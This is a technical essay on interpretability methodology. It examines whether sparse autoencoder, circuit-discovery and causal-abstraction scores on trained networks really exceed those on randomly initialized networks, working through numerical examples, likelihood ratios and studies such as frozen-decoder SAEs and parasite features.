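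The test is also noisy with a single latent. Chanin repeated SAEBench's tests on an unchanged SAE with different random seeds and calculated the smallest difference that two single runs could reliably detect, which was 0.035 for the top latent and 0.012 for the top five. The 0.029 gap in the paper's abstract would therefore be too small to detect with single runs, while the corresponding 0.052 gap with five latents would be easy to detect.

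Sparse probing can partly measure what an SAE has learned. On artificial data with known features, Chanin found that SAEs with higher single-latent accuracy also tended to recover the true features better, with a rank correlation of 0.70. But probing with 16 latents didn't separate good SAEs from mediocre ones, because nearly every trained SAE scored above 99%, although their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

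### What a causal-editing score of 0.5 means

The causal-editing score comes from a test that Huang, Wu and colleagues introduced in *RAVEL* (2024). It is the average of two numbers,

score = (cause + isolation) / 2,

where *cause* is how often the edit changes the intended attribute and *isolation* is how often the other attributes stay the same. An edit that does nothing has a cause of 0 and an isolation of 1, so it scores 0.5. So does an edit that turns Paris into Tokyo in every respect, with a cause of 1 and an isolation of 0.

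That makes two of the three settings nearly useless for this comparison. On layer 19 of Gemma, the fully trained SAEs scored about 0.51 and the frozen ones 0.49 to 0.51. On Llama, the trained SAEs scored 0.53 and the frozen ones 0.48 to 0.52. The frozen SAEs come close to the trained ones because the trained ones barely edit anything cleanly. A supervised method that Karvonen and colleagues used as an upper reference point scored 0.87.

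The choice of layer may be the cause. *RAVEL* also reports scores that vary a lot between layers. One possible reason is that the edit applies only to the last token of the city's name, and by a late layer, attention may already have copied the relevant facts to later tokens.

Layer 12 of Gemma gives a better test. The trained BatchTopK SAE there scored 0.22 above the do-nothing level, the frozen encoder 0.14, the frozen decoder 0.05, and the soft-frozen decoder 0.23. All eight comparisons with a fully frozen encoder or decoder on this layer were significant, but neither comparison with a soft-frozen decoder was.

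These differences may understate what the frozen SAEs can do. Karvonen and colleagues explain that their procedure puts the SAE's reconstruction into the model without adding back the reconstruction error. Poor reconstruction can therefore spoil the model's other answers and push the score below 0.5, as happened to Chanin's shuffled and random SAEs, which scored 0.29. The frozen encoder explained less than half of the variance and still scored 0.64, so its latents must have carried some usable information about cities and people.

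Some of that success may come from the test itself. The procedure chooses which latents to swap by training a mask, with one entry per latent, on 7,000 examples. The mask is supervised, like a probe, and with 73,728 latents to choose from, it could combine latents that mean little individually into a useful edit.

### How much a nearly random direction can learn

The soft-frozen decoder is the only baseline that matches the trained SAE on causal editing, so the argument depends heavily on how random its directions are. In high-dimensional space, a direction can change substantially and still have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point.

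Let *r* be a latent's random starting direction and *f* the direction of some feature it would help to represent, both of length 1. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√2304 = 1/48 ≈ 0.02, so *r* and *f* are almost perpendicular. If they are exactly perpendicular, the latent can move to

*d* = 0.8*r* + 0.6*f*,

which has length 1, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its similarity to its start is *d* · *r* = 0.8, as the constraint requires, and its similarity to the feature is *d* · *f* = 0.6. That is about 30 times the typical value for a random pair.

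If *r* and *f* have a similarity of *s*, the latent's similarity to *f* can be at most 0.8*s* + 0.6√(1 − *s*²). Among 73,728 random directions, the one closest to a given feature has an *s* of about 0.09, which raises the limit to about 0.67.

An edit using such a direction would push the activation partly toward the feature and partly in a random direction. The random part may do little harm because it is nearly perpendicular to most of the directions the network uses. This could explain why the soft-frozen decoder edits as well as a fully trained one, but nobody has checked whether its directions point partly toward features.

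In a different calculation, Korznikov and colleagues show that the probability that an arbitrary feature direction lies within the region any of the 73,728 latents can reach is less than 10⁻³¹⁵. The calculation is correct, and it means that the soft-frozen decoder almost certainly can't point exactly along a given feature. But the bound doesn't cover decoder directions with a similarity of 0.6 to the feature, which may still be useful.

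They also tried stricter constraints on the BatchTopK SAE. The table adds the limiting case, a fully frozen decoder with uniformly random directions. It also adds the furthest that each constraint lets a direction move toward a perpendicular feature.

| Minimum similarity to start | Possible similarity to a feature | Explained variance | Probing, top latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
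| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No constraint | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

Korznikov and colleagues point out that probing and causal editing scores change little between 0.80 and 0.95, and conclude that these metrics are too insensitive to certify feature learning. The causal editing result may have another explanation, because the score rises from 0.562 with the frozen decoder to 0.681 when the directions can move slightly, which closes three quarters of the gap to the fully trained SAE. At 0.95, the learned part makes up only about 10% of a direction's squared length, but it seems to account for most of the improvement over the frozen decoder.

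This pattern does not appear in probing, where the frozen decoder does slightly better than all three soft-frozen ones. That fits with the fact that probing tests the encoder.

### The lazy-training hypothesis

Korznikov and colleagues designed the soft-frozen decoder to test their "lazy training" hypothesis, that SAEs reduce reconstruction error by slightly adjusting random directions, without learning new ones. They got the idea from watching a JumpReLU SAE train. After 5% of training, it explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most decoder directions had barely moved. After 10%, it explained 82%, and the directions' similarities to their initial values were still around 0.8.

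By the argument above, a direction at 0.8 could already have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature. These measurements also cover only the first tenth of training. Unexplained variance fell from 20% to 14% after the 5% mark, and the directions may have moved much further in that time.

Research on repeated training runs gives some evidence against the strongest form of the hypothesis. Chanin cites work by Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random seeds share only about 30% of their features. If all directions stayed near their random starts, the runs should share almost none, although the result is usually treated as a criticism of SAEs because the other 70% depend on the seed. Two directions that each have a similarity of 0.6 to the same feature, and are otherwise random, have a similarity of only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 to each other. Directions that agree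 closely across runs must therefore have moved further from their starts than these two.

A more direct test would be to subtract each soft-frozen direction's random initial value and compare the remainder with the directions of fully trained SAEs and with the remainders from other seeds. If either comparison showed a match, the soft-frozen decoder would have learned much the same features as an ordinary SAE. If neither did, the case for lazy training would be much stronger.

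The latest version of the paper describes the mechanism more cautiously, suggesting that the encoder mainly learns which of many random directions to combine for each input, but noting that this is unconfirmed. The results with the frozen decoder show that such selection can help. Any fixed set of 160 perpendicular directions would capture only about 7% of the variance of data spread evenly over 2,304 dimensions, whereas the frozen decoder with uniformly random directions explained 43% of the variance in Gemma's activations. Part of this result must be due to the activations varying much more in some directions than in others.

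### The revised conclusion

In the first version of their paper, from February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the abstract for the 2026 ICML conference, they conclude instead that current metrics are "insufficient to certify" that SAEs have learned meaningful features. In the latest version, they add that the findings are a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

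The evidence supports the revised conclusion better. An SAE with a random decoder can score well on auto-interpretability, and one with partly random directions can match a trained SAE at causal editing, so high scores on those tests don't show that the decoder directions are the network's own features. But what an SAE has learned still affects its scores. In Chanin's comparison, the fully random SAE scored below the original on all six SAEBench tests, and most of Korznikov and colleagues' own significance tests favor the trained SAEs.

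## Circuits and causal alignments found in random networks

Probe accuracy and feature scores measure what a researcher can read from a network's activations, which may include information the network never uses. Researchers expected interventions to avoid this problem. If changing part of the activations changes the network's answer exactly as an algorithm predicts, the network presumably uses that part as the algorithm describes. A random network can't do the task, so it should contain no circuit or algorithm for doing it.

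That reasoning works for a single intervention chosen in advance. In practice, researchers search through many possible circuits, or train a function that determines what to change, and keep whatever works best. The search uses the correct answers, as probe training does, so it can supply knowledge of the task that the network lacks.

### How researchers score a circuit

Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit's output matches the full network's. To run a circuit alone, researchers keep its connections and replace the signals on all the others with zeros, with averages over many inputs, or with activations from a different input, which they call resampling. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, define the faithfulness of a circuit *S* as the negative Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

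*F*(*S*) = −average over inputs of Σ *p*(*y*) ln[*p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*)],

where *p*(*y*) and *q*(*y*) are the probabilities that the full network and the circuit give to each output *y*. A perfect circuit scores 0.

A common test is indirect object identification. Given "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". If the full model gives Juana a probability of 0.8 and Kristi 0.2, while the circuit gives them 0.6 and 0.4, then

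*F* = −[0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4)] ≈ −0.09.

This score can mislead on a random network because it compares the circuit's output with the network's output, not with the right answer. An untrained language model gives nearly the same probabilities whatever the input, so resampling most of its connections barely changes its output, and almost any circuit looks faithful. A test on random networks needs to measure whether the circuit performs the task.

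### The reset-network test

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that finds circuits without human guidance. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes ACDC as removing the connections a task doesn't need. These are the connections between attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) and MLPs. ACDC works backward from the output, replacing the signal at each connection with one from an altered input and measuring the KL divergence. If the divergence rises by less than a set threshold, ACDC removes the connection permanently.

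ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 connections in a small GPT-2 model on a task that requires completing a sentence with a later year than one already mentioned. There are about 10²¹⁰ ways to choose 68 connections from 32,000, so even a network that can't do the task might contain a subgraph that seems to do it.

ACDC was tested on reset networks, made by shuffling the query, key and value matrices that control how attention moves information between tokens. These networks should be unable to do the task, so any circuit found in one is spurious. According to Bau Lab's *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, two competing methods still seemed to find circuits with low loss on the task, while ACDC did not.

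Subnetwork probing, one of the two methods, uses gradient descent to learn which parts of the network to keep. This is a kind of training, because switching parts off changes what the network computes, so the method could build a working circuit out of random parts. That explanation doesn't fit the other method, HISP, which only ranks attention heads by their estimated importance.

The reset-network test measures how easily a method finds circuits that aren't there, but not how well it finds real ones, so a method that never returned a circuit would pass. Bau Lab also reports that ACDC was worse than subnetwork probing at recovering circuits that researchers had already identified, with an area under the curve of 0.596 against 0.692, where guessing gives 0.5.

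### Comparing a circuit with random subgraphs

Shi and colleagues used random circuits from the same trained network to test individual circuits instead of methods. They formalized three requirements: the circuit should preserve the model's behavior, the behavior should be localized in the circuit, and the circuit should have no unnecessary parts. They applied the tests to six published circuits. The circuits that researchers had built by hand matched the requirements well, while those discovered in trained transformers matched them to varying degrees.

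Comparing a circuit with random subgraphs is a lenient test if the circuit came from a search. Suppose a search tries 10,000 subgraphs whose scores differ only by chance and returns the best. That circuit will almost certainly beat at least 96 of 100 newly drawn subgraphs and pass the test. Running the whole search on many reset networks, and comparing the original circuit with the best one from each, would account for this.

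### When faithfulness favors the worse circuit

Even on a trained network, the more faithful of two circuits isn't always the better one. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that ACDC and three other methods found for four tasks in pretrained language models. They measured each circuit's faithfulness on one set of prompts, then measured on another set how often it gave the full model's answer (or, for the task with years, a correct one). Under resampling, the more faithful circuit did worse on the second measure in between 13% and 24% of pairs.

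Most of these errors were small. In misranked pairs, the circuit that each method ranked higher was worse by one or two percentage points on average. Each circuit was run on 100 test prompts three times, with different replacement signals each time, so one point is three answers out of 300.

Replacing signals with zeros caused much larger errors. When Geng and colleagues made variants of the published circuit for the task with years, faithfulness under zero replacement misranked 53% of pairs, more than the 50% expected by chance. In those pairs, the circuit ranked higher was worse by an average of 26 points. However, the second measure always used resampling, so part of this result comes from the difference between the two kinds of replacement.

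Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to "context distortion", in which replacing the signals outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the circuit's own parts. One circuit may happen to be less affected by the replacements than another. Restoring some of the intact model's signals corrected the ranking in 96 of 100 misranked pairs, and the corrections held on new prompts. The search could try up to 50 restorations per pair, which made success easier, but in 60 cases restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of signals was enough. These experiments did not include random networks, but they suggest that a small difference in faithfulness between a trained and a random network could come from the replacement signals.

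### How many explanations fit one small network

Several incompatible explanations can also each get a perfect score. Identifiability means that the evidence singles out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), which predates the dead salmons paper, Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested for identifiability on networks small enough to enumerate the possible explanations. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

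They ran every subgraph as if it were a complete network and calculated its circuit error, the share of inputs on which its answer differed from the full network's. The error was zero for 85 circuits. They then looked for ways to label the units of each of these circuits as logic gates that were consistent with the activations, and found 45,543 labelings, or about 536 per circuit. Finally, they worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that could hold the algorithms' variables. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), including some for each algorithm.

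Some of these explanations disagree less than the totals suggest. In a network that Méloux and colleagues describe in detail, one unit has three levels of activation, depending on whether zero, one or two inputs are 1. The unit computes "not both" if the boundary between 0 and 1 is at −0.003, and "neither" if it is at 0.321. A description with three values would cover both readings, but the study allowed only two. Requiring perfect IIA also left only 4 of the 56 possible formulas for XOR in that network.

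Larger networks had many more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labeled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labeled circuit. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

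Méloux and colleagues also found multiple explanations in random networks that happened to compute a logic gate, though they give no counts. These networks are unusual baselines because they perform the task, so an explanation of how one computes XOR could be correct even though the network is untrained. The result suggests that a network can have multiple explanations without training, but it doesn't show that the method finds XOR in networks that can't compute it.

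### Two pathways that copy the same input

A simpler example shows how the ambiguity arises and how further interventions can remove it. Let *X* be an input that is either 0 or 1. Two units, *A* and *B*, each copy *X*, and the output is 1 if *A* or *B* is 1. The output always equals *X*, so ordinary inputs can't distinguish among the four explanations in the table, but setting one unit at a time to 0 can. The table gives each explanation's predicted output when *X* is 1.

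| Explanation | No intervention | *A* set to 0 | *B* set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output copies *A* | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Output copies *B* | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Output needs either one | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output needs both | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The actual network outputs 1 in all three cases, which fits only the third explanation.

When *X* is 1, the output is overdetermined, meaning that either *A* or *B* alone would be enough to produce it. A researcher who removed each unit separately would see no effect and might conclude that neither matters. A circuit search that sets excluded units to zero leads to a different mistake, because the path through *A* alone looks like a perfect circuit, and so does the path through *B* alone. If excluded units are resampled instead, and *X* is equally often 0 and 1, the circuit through *A* fails whenever *X* is 0 and the resampled value of *B* is 1, which happens a quarter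 of the time. Only the circuit that contains both units then scores 100%.

This kind of redundancy could explain why ACDC's results are unstable. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), ACDC returned substantially different circuits when only the order of testing attention heads within each layer changed. In the two-unit network, with zeros as replacements, ACDC would remove whichever unit it tested first and then have to keep the other. So an algorithm can pass the reset-network test and still return just one of several equally good circuits from a trained network.

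Adding interventions gets harder as the number of pathways grows. Twenty units that all copied *X* would have more than a million combinations of settings. Most of these would also put the network in states it never reaches on its own, because the copies normally agree.

Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control the network may not need a unique explanation. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. But a safety argument that relied on a model having one particular mechanism would need evidence against the alternatives.

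### Interchange interventions and alignment maps

Causal abstraction tests swap activations from a source input *s* into a run on a base input *b*, and make the matching change to one variable of the algorithm. In symbols,

IIA = average over pairs (*b*, *s*) of 1[network's output = algorithm's output],

where the bracketed term is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't.

A variable may be spread over many units, so researchers first apply an alignment map φ, an invertible function that expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. They copy some of these coordinates from the source to the base and then apply φ⁻¹ to return to ordinary activations. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues developed, trains φ by gradient descent until the network's outputs after the swaps match the algorithm's. The causal-editing test for sparse autoencoders also uses training,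 but only to choose which latents to swap.

If φ is a rotation, the swap turns the base activation *h*(*b*) into

*h*′ = *h*(*b*) + *P*[*h*(*s*) − *h*(*b*)],

where *P* keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the chosen coordinates. The activation can therefore move only by part of the actual difference between the two inputs. A non-linear map doesn't have this limit and can send the activation almost anywhere.

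### Why an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under a few conditions, every algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to every network that solves it if φ can be any invertible function. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for sentences and digital images. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer, and every possible answer must be reachable from some activation in each layer. The network also needs enough units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.

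The proof constructs φ as a kind of lookup table. In a simple version with one variable and one layer, φ sends the activation for the *i*th input to the coordinates (*i*, *i*), so either coordinate identifies the input. The first coordinate stands for the algorithm's variable. Swapping in the variable from another input *j* gives (*j*, *i*), which no input produces naturally. The algorithm specifies the right answer for this combination, and some activation makes the rest of the network give that answer, so φ⁻¹ is defined to send (*j*, *i*) to that activation.

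For φ to be invertible, each combination needs its own activation. Small changes to an activation leave the network's answer the same, so each answer has uncountably many activations. There are only countably many combinations, so there are always enough activations. If the researcher swaps nothing, φ⁻¹ returns the original activation and the network gives its usual answer, which is correct because the network solves the task. The full proof repeats the construction layer by layer.

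With 1,000 inputs, the table needs 999,000 entries for combinations of different inputs, and its answers come from the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

The theorem doesn't cover random networks, since it assumes the network solves the task. In the simple version, though, that assumption matters only when the base and source are the same input, because every other swap produces a new combination. A random network that met the other conditions could therefore get an IIA close to 100%. Sutter and colleagues prove that randomly initialized transformers almost surely meet the condition that different inputs have different activations.

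### Results on random and partly trained networks

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find one. In their first task, a small network received four vectors and had to output whether comparing the first two gave the same result as comparing the last two. On the trained network, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which would suggest that the variables were easier to find in the earlier layers. Non-linear maps scored almost perfectly in every layer, so that pattern depended on the type of map. On randomly initialized networks, the most complex map achieved an IIA of over 80% in the best of five runs, compared with about 50% for guessing.

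Training didn't always find the map that exists according to the theorem. For one algorithm, which stored the first vector and worked out the answer later, IIA stayed around 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the non-linear map being too small.

The second task was indirect object identification, with Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with random models of every size, and less well with the fully trained models of 31 million and 70 million parameters. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training, the activations of small models bunch together in a few directions, making the information harder for the map to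 extract.

In checkpoints from the largest model, the result depended on the map. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. A map with eight layers had nearly perfect IIA throughout training, including before the first step. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only as training progressed. Linear maps came close to perfect IIA only on the fully trained model, and their IIA roughly followed the model's own accuracy.

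### Limiting what the map can learn

The checkpoint results support allowing only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues find this restriction intuitive but say they can't justify it formally. But linear IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so a linear map may also learn some of the task. It has plenty of freedom to do so, since choosing a 512-dimensional subspace of a 1,024-dimensional layer means setting 512 × 512 = 262,144 independent numbers. A linear map would also miss any variable the network stores non-linearly.

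Testing on held-out inputs is another check, but the choice of inputs matters. The maps for indirect object identification worked on new sentences with familiar names, but when Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, IIA on the test sentences was low. The map had probably learned which activations make the model output each familiar name, which would not help with a new name.

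Researchers can also report the IIA of a random model alongside that of the trained one. Sutter and colleagues note that Geiger and colleagues and Arora and colleagues, using linear maps, had sometimes found scores above chance on random models. For a linear map, the difference between the trained and random models' scores estimates how much the match depends on training. For the eight-layer map on the largest Pythia model, the difference would be close to zero, which would show that the map was too powerful to test the algorithm.

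### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that, even in a trained network, linear maps can find algorithms the network doesn't use. In a thought experiment, they add a unit to a language model. The unit records the gender of a sentence's subject, as −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", but it has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the output. Another direction in the same layer controls the next verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values giving "are".

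Suppose, to put numbers on it, that every sentence in the test has a singular subject and a value of −0.4 in the verb direction. Writing gender first and verb number second, the base sentence about a man is at (−1, −0.4) and the source sentence about a woman is at (1, −0.4). The difference between them is (2, 0). If the alignment map picks the direction halfway between the two, *u* = (1, 1)/√2, the swap gives

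*h*′ = (−1, −0.4) + *u*[*u* · (2, 0)] = (−1, −0.4) + (1, 1) = (0, 0.6).

The verb value is now positive, so the model continues "The man next to the counter" with "are". The subject's gender appears to control the verb's number only because the map connects them. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They prove that an invertible linear map can always create a parasite feature if one direction separates the two groups of inputs clearly enough, relative to the spread within each group, and another direction steers the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

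They produced this effect in Pythia-1B with a rotation followed by a linear map on just two of the coordinates. Checking the model without the intervention exposes the error, because it doesn't give women plural verbs and so can't be following that rule.

Their second case is harder to dismiss because the model does perform the task. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of two-digit additions right, and an existing benchmark includes the hypothesis that it stores whether to carry a 1. Adding 27 and 64 requires a carry and gives 91. Replacing the stored value with the one from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, should change the answer to 81. Rotations couldn't produce this effect reliably, but the slightly more flexible map could. But in the two coordinates that map used, the direction that separated sums with and without a carry was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer. For ordinary subject-verb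 agreement, which the model does learn, the two directions overlapped.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues then removed those two dimensions from the model's activations. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, which suggests that the model hardly uses them to add. Removing random pairs of dimensions gave an average accuracy of 99.12%, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points over ten trials. The 98.8% result is about 2.5 standard deviations below that average, so the two dimensions may contribute slightly.

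Parasite features may not require training. Random layers keep words distinguishable, and changing a network's final activations can steer its output even when its weights are random. This could be one reason linear maps sometimes score above chance on random models. But a trained network may separate the inputs more cleanly, so a parasite feature in it could still score higher than one in any random network. A more direct control would be to test the same kind of map on the same trained network with an algorithm that makes no sense, such as the rule that gives women plural verbs.

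## What follows when a random network matches the score

Several interpretability scores are about as high on random networks as on trained ones. The usual argument from such a match has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A random network contains no learned mechanism.
2. The method scores as high on the random network as on the trained one.
3. So a high score is not evidence that a network has learned a mechanism.

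Here, a mechanism is a computation that produces some of the network's behavior, such as tracking the discs on an Othello board. The argument works when both premises hold for the score, but either can fail. Even when both hold, the argument shows only that the score is not evidence for or against a mechanism.

### The argument as a likelihood ratio

Let *M* be the claim that the network has learned the mechanism, and *S* the observation that the method gave it a high score. Bayes' rule says how far *S* should change the odds on *M*:

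P(*M* | *S*) / P(not *M* | *S*) = [P(*M*) / P(not *M*)] × [P(*S* | *M*) / P(*S* | not *M*)].

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. Random networks lack the mechanism, so the share of them that score highly is an estimate of P(*S* | not *M*).

In an invented example, a researcher initially thinks there is a 25% chance that the network has the mechanism, or odds of 1 to 3. Of the networks that have it, 90% score highly. The table compares a metric that few random networks pass with one that most pass.

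| Random networks that score highly | Likelihood ratio of a high score | Probability after a high score | Probability after a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 | 86% | 3% |
| 85% | 0.90 / 0.85 ≈ 1.06 | 26% | 18% |

With the second metric, a high score raises the researcher's confidence only from 25% to 26%. Someone who was already 90% sure, perhaps because of an intervention experiment, would still be about 90% sure. The match removes the support that the score seemed to give but doesn't weaken any other evidence.

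### What a random network contains

The first premise is true by construction if every weight is random. It is false for a baseline that keeps the trained embeddings, as in the test on place names, so a match with such a baseline doesn't show that the score is independent of learning. Trained embeddings don't account for the main result of Heap and colleagues, since their networks with random embeddings scored about as high as those that kept the trained ones.

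A network with no learned mechanism can still compute something. For example, one latent in a fully re-randomized Pythia model responds to the word "vegetables", and a description that correctly predicts this deserves its high score. Equal scores for a trained and a random network therefore don't show that the method is worthless or that the two networks are alike. The mistake is to treat an accurate description as evidence of learning.

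An earlier version of Heap and colleagues' paper set the stricter standard that a technique for understanding learned computations should distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. This is fair, but a technique can meet that standard if its explanations differ in content between the two, even if they score equally for accuracy.

Biderman and colleagues point out that some of the structure researchers find may come from the researchers' own minds rather than from the data or the network. A random baseline controls for this too, if the same people, or the same language model, interpret both networks without knowing which is which.

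### What equal scores can hide

The second premise depends on what "as high" means. Heap and colleagues compared averages, and very different sets of latents can have the same average. In a hypothetical example, 60% of a trained network's latents respond to single tokens and score 0.95, while the other 40% respond to the meaning of a passage and score 0.70. In the random network, 70% respond to single tokens and score 0.95, while the other 30% respond to nothing in particular and score 0.62. Both averages are 0.85, although only the trained network has latents that depend on meaning.

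A commenter in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* quotes a 2023 passage in which Anthropic's researchers describe a one-layer model with random weights. Many of its latents responded to single tokens, such as "span" and "file". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary subsets of recognizable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not find interpretations that made much sense. They concluded that training had given the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would.

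Scores may also be equal because the metric has no room to show a difference. P(*S* | *M*) can't exceed 1, so the likelihood ratio of a high score can't exceed 1 / P(*S* | not *M*). If 98% of random networks score high, the ratio is at most about 1.02, however good the trained network is. Chanin's probes with 16 latents had this problem. Scores near the bottom of the metric's range can also hide a difference, as in the causal-editing tests where even fully trained SAEs barely beat an edit that does nothing.

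Finally, researchers sometimes call two scores equal because the difference between them isn't significant. Suppose a score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, and there are three runs on each side. The standard error of the difference is

2 × √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 1.6 points,

and with so few runs, the 95% confidence interval extends about 4.5 points either way. An observed gap of 1 point is then compatible with a true gap anywhere between −3.5 and 5.5. To show that the true gap is under 1 point, the researcher would need more than 30 runs on each side, even if the observed gap were zero.

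### Metric, method and claim

When a random network matches a trained network's score, the result can count against the metric (such as the average auto-interpretability score), the method (such as training SAEs on activations), or a particular claim about a model (such as that one of its latents represents a certain company). Someone can reject the metric and keep the other two. The latent's description may still predict its activity on new text, and an intervention may still show that the model uses the latent.

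What a matching result means depends on whether the researchers compared the explanations themselves or only their scores. Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps and found that those from guided backpropagation barely changed when the network's weights were randomized. This counts against the method as a source of information about what the network learned. Heap and colleagues compared scores, but the latents behind those scores differed in kind, so their result counts against the metric.

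Random controls can also test a single claim. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues examine a prize-winning paper about how language models arrange concepts in space. They argue that a random control gives similar results, which undermines that paper's conclusions. Other claims about the geometry of features would need their own controls.

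The main studies of SAEs now criticize only the metrics. In an earlier version of their paper, Heap and colleagues suggested that SAEs give limited insight into what a model has learned to compute, but they now write that their result does not imply that SAEs fail to learn meaningful features of trained models. Korznikov and colleagues also moved from a conclusion about SAEs to one about evaluation. They now offer their frozen baselines as a minimal check, and say that a new kind of SAE that clearly beat these baselines would provide stronger evidence of real feature learning.

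Some readers have drawn the broader conclusion anyway. The forum poster who asked about the "SAE = dead salmon news" describes the new papers as strongly questioning whether SAEs learn anything meaningful. One commenter who replied blames the evaluation and would "strongly bet" that SAE features from random networks are much worse than those from real language models. Biderman and colleagues write that plausible interpretations of untrained networks call both SAEs and saliency maps into question as ways to understand a trained model. That is reasonable for some saliency maps but goes beyond the evidence on SAEs.

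Concluding from a match that the method failed also requires assuming that the metric would have shown a gap if the method had found real features. Korznikov and colleagues assumed this in the first version of their paper, writing that SAEs that discover meaningful features should strongly outperform SAEs with random parts. Suppose a metric shows a gap for 90% of SAEs that have learned real features and 10% of those that haven't. Finding no gap then has a likelihood ratio of 0.10 / 0.90, or about 0.11, which is strong evidence against the SAE. If the metric shows a gap for only 15% of the SAEs with real features and still 10% of the others, the ratio is 0.85 / 0.90, or about 0.94, and the match is almost no evidence against the SAE. So the more a match convinces someone that the metric is insensitive, the less reason they have to count it against the method.

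There are also reasons to doubt SAEs that don't depend on random networks. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the interpretability researcher agarriga mentions that SAEs still explain only about 80% of the variance in activations, and that a Google DeepMind team was disappointed with them and turned to probes. But agarriga calls "SAEs don't work" an overcorrection and thinks Heap and colleagues mostly showed that automatic interpretation is still poor.

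Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* makes a more basic objection, which is that any method that breaks down each layer's activations in isolation is likely to find features of the activations, which help explain their statistical structure, rather than features of the model, which its own computations use. This would be a problem even if every random network scored zero. One of the post's writers agreed in the comments that the argument is not conclusive. It is useful for a language model to represent the structure of its data, so the two kinds of feature may often coincide. A latent for "vegetables" could appear in both a random and a trained network, and the trained network could still use it to predict the next word.

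### Which errors a random baseline exposes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways an interpretability result can go wrong. The last column of the table below shows what a random baseline can reveal about each.

| Failure | What goes wrong | What a random baseline can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the seed, data or settings, or on many uncorrected tests | False alarms, if the researcher repeats the whole search on each random network |
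| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the allowed kind fits poorly | Very little |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Whether the search is flexible enough to fit almost anything |
| Mismatch between measure and claim | The researcher measures one thing and claims another | Credit given to training for structure that doesn't need it |

A random baseline can make a misspecified explanation look good. Suppose a linear probe explains 30% of the variation in some property on a trained network and 5% on random ones. The score on the trained network is much higher, but the probe still misses 70% of the variation, perhaps because the network stores the property in a form that no linear probe can read. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting how much error remains under the best explanation found.

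They regard non-identifiability as the deepest of the four problems and divide it into two kinds. Underspecification, where many different models can fit the same data, mainly affects probes, saliency maps and SAEs. The usual remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation, for example by limiting the size of a probe. Overdetermination, as in the network with two redundant pathways, mainly affects circuits and other causal methods, and the remedy is to try more interventions. A random network helps little with overdetermination because it usually doesn't perform the task and so has no redundant pathways for it.

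A random baseline is most useful for detecting a mismatch between what a researcher measured and what they claimed, but it detects only one kind. If the researcher claims that a network learned a property, the baseline can show that the property is readable without training, as sentiment was in the random BERT. A claim that the network uses the property needs a different test.

### When the trained network scores higher

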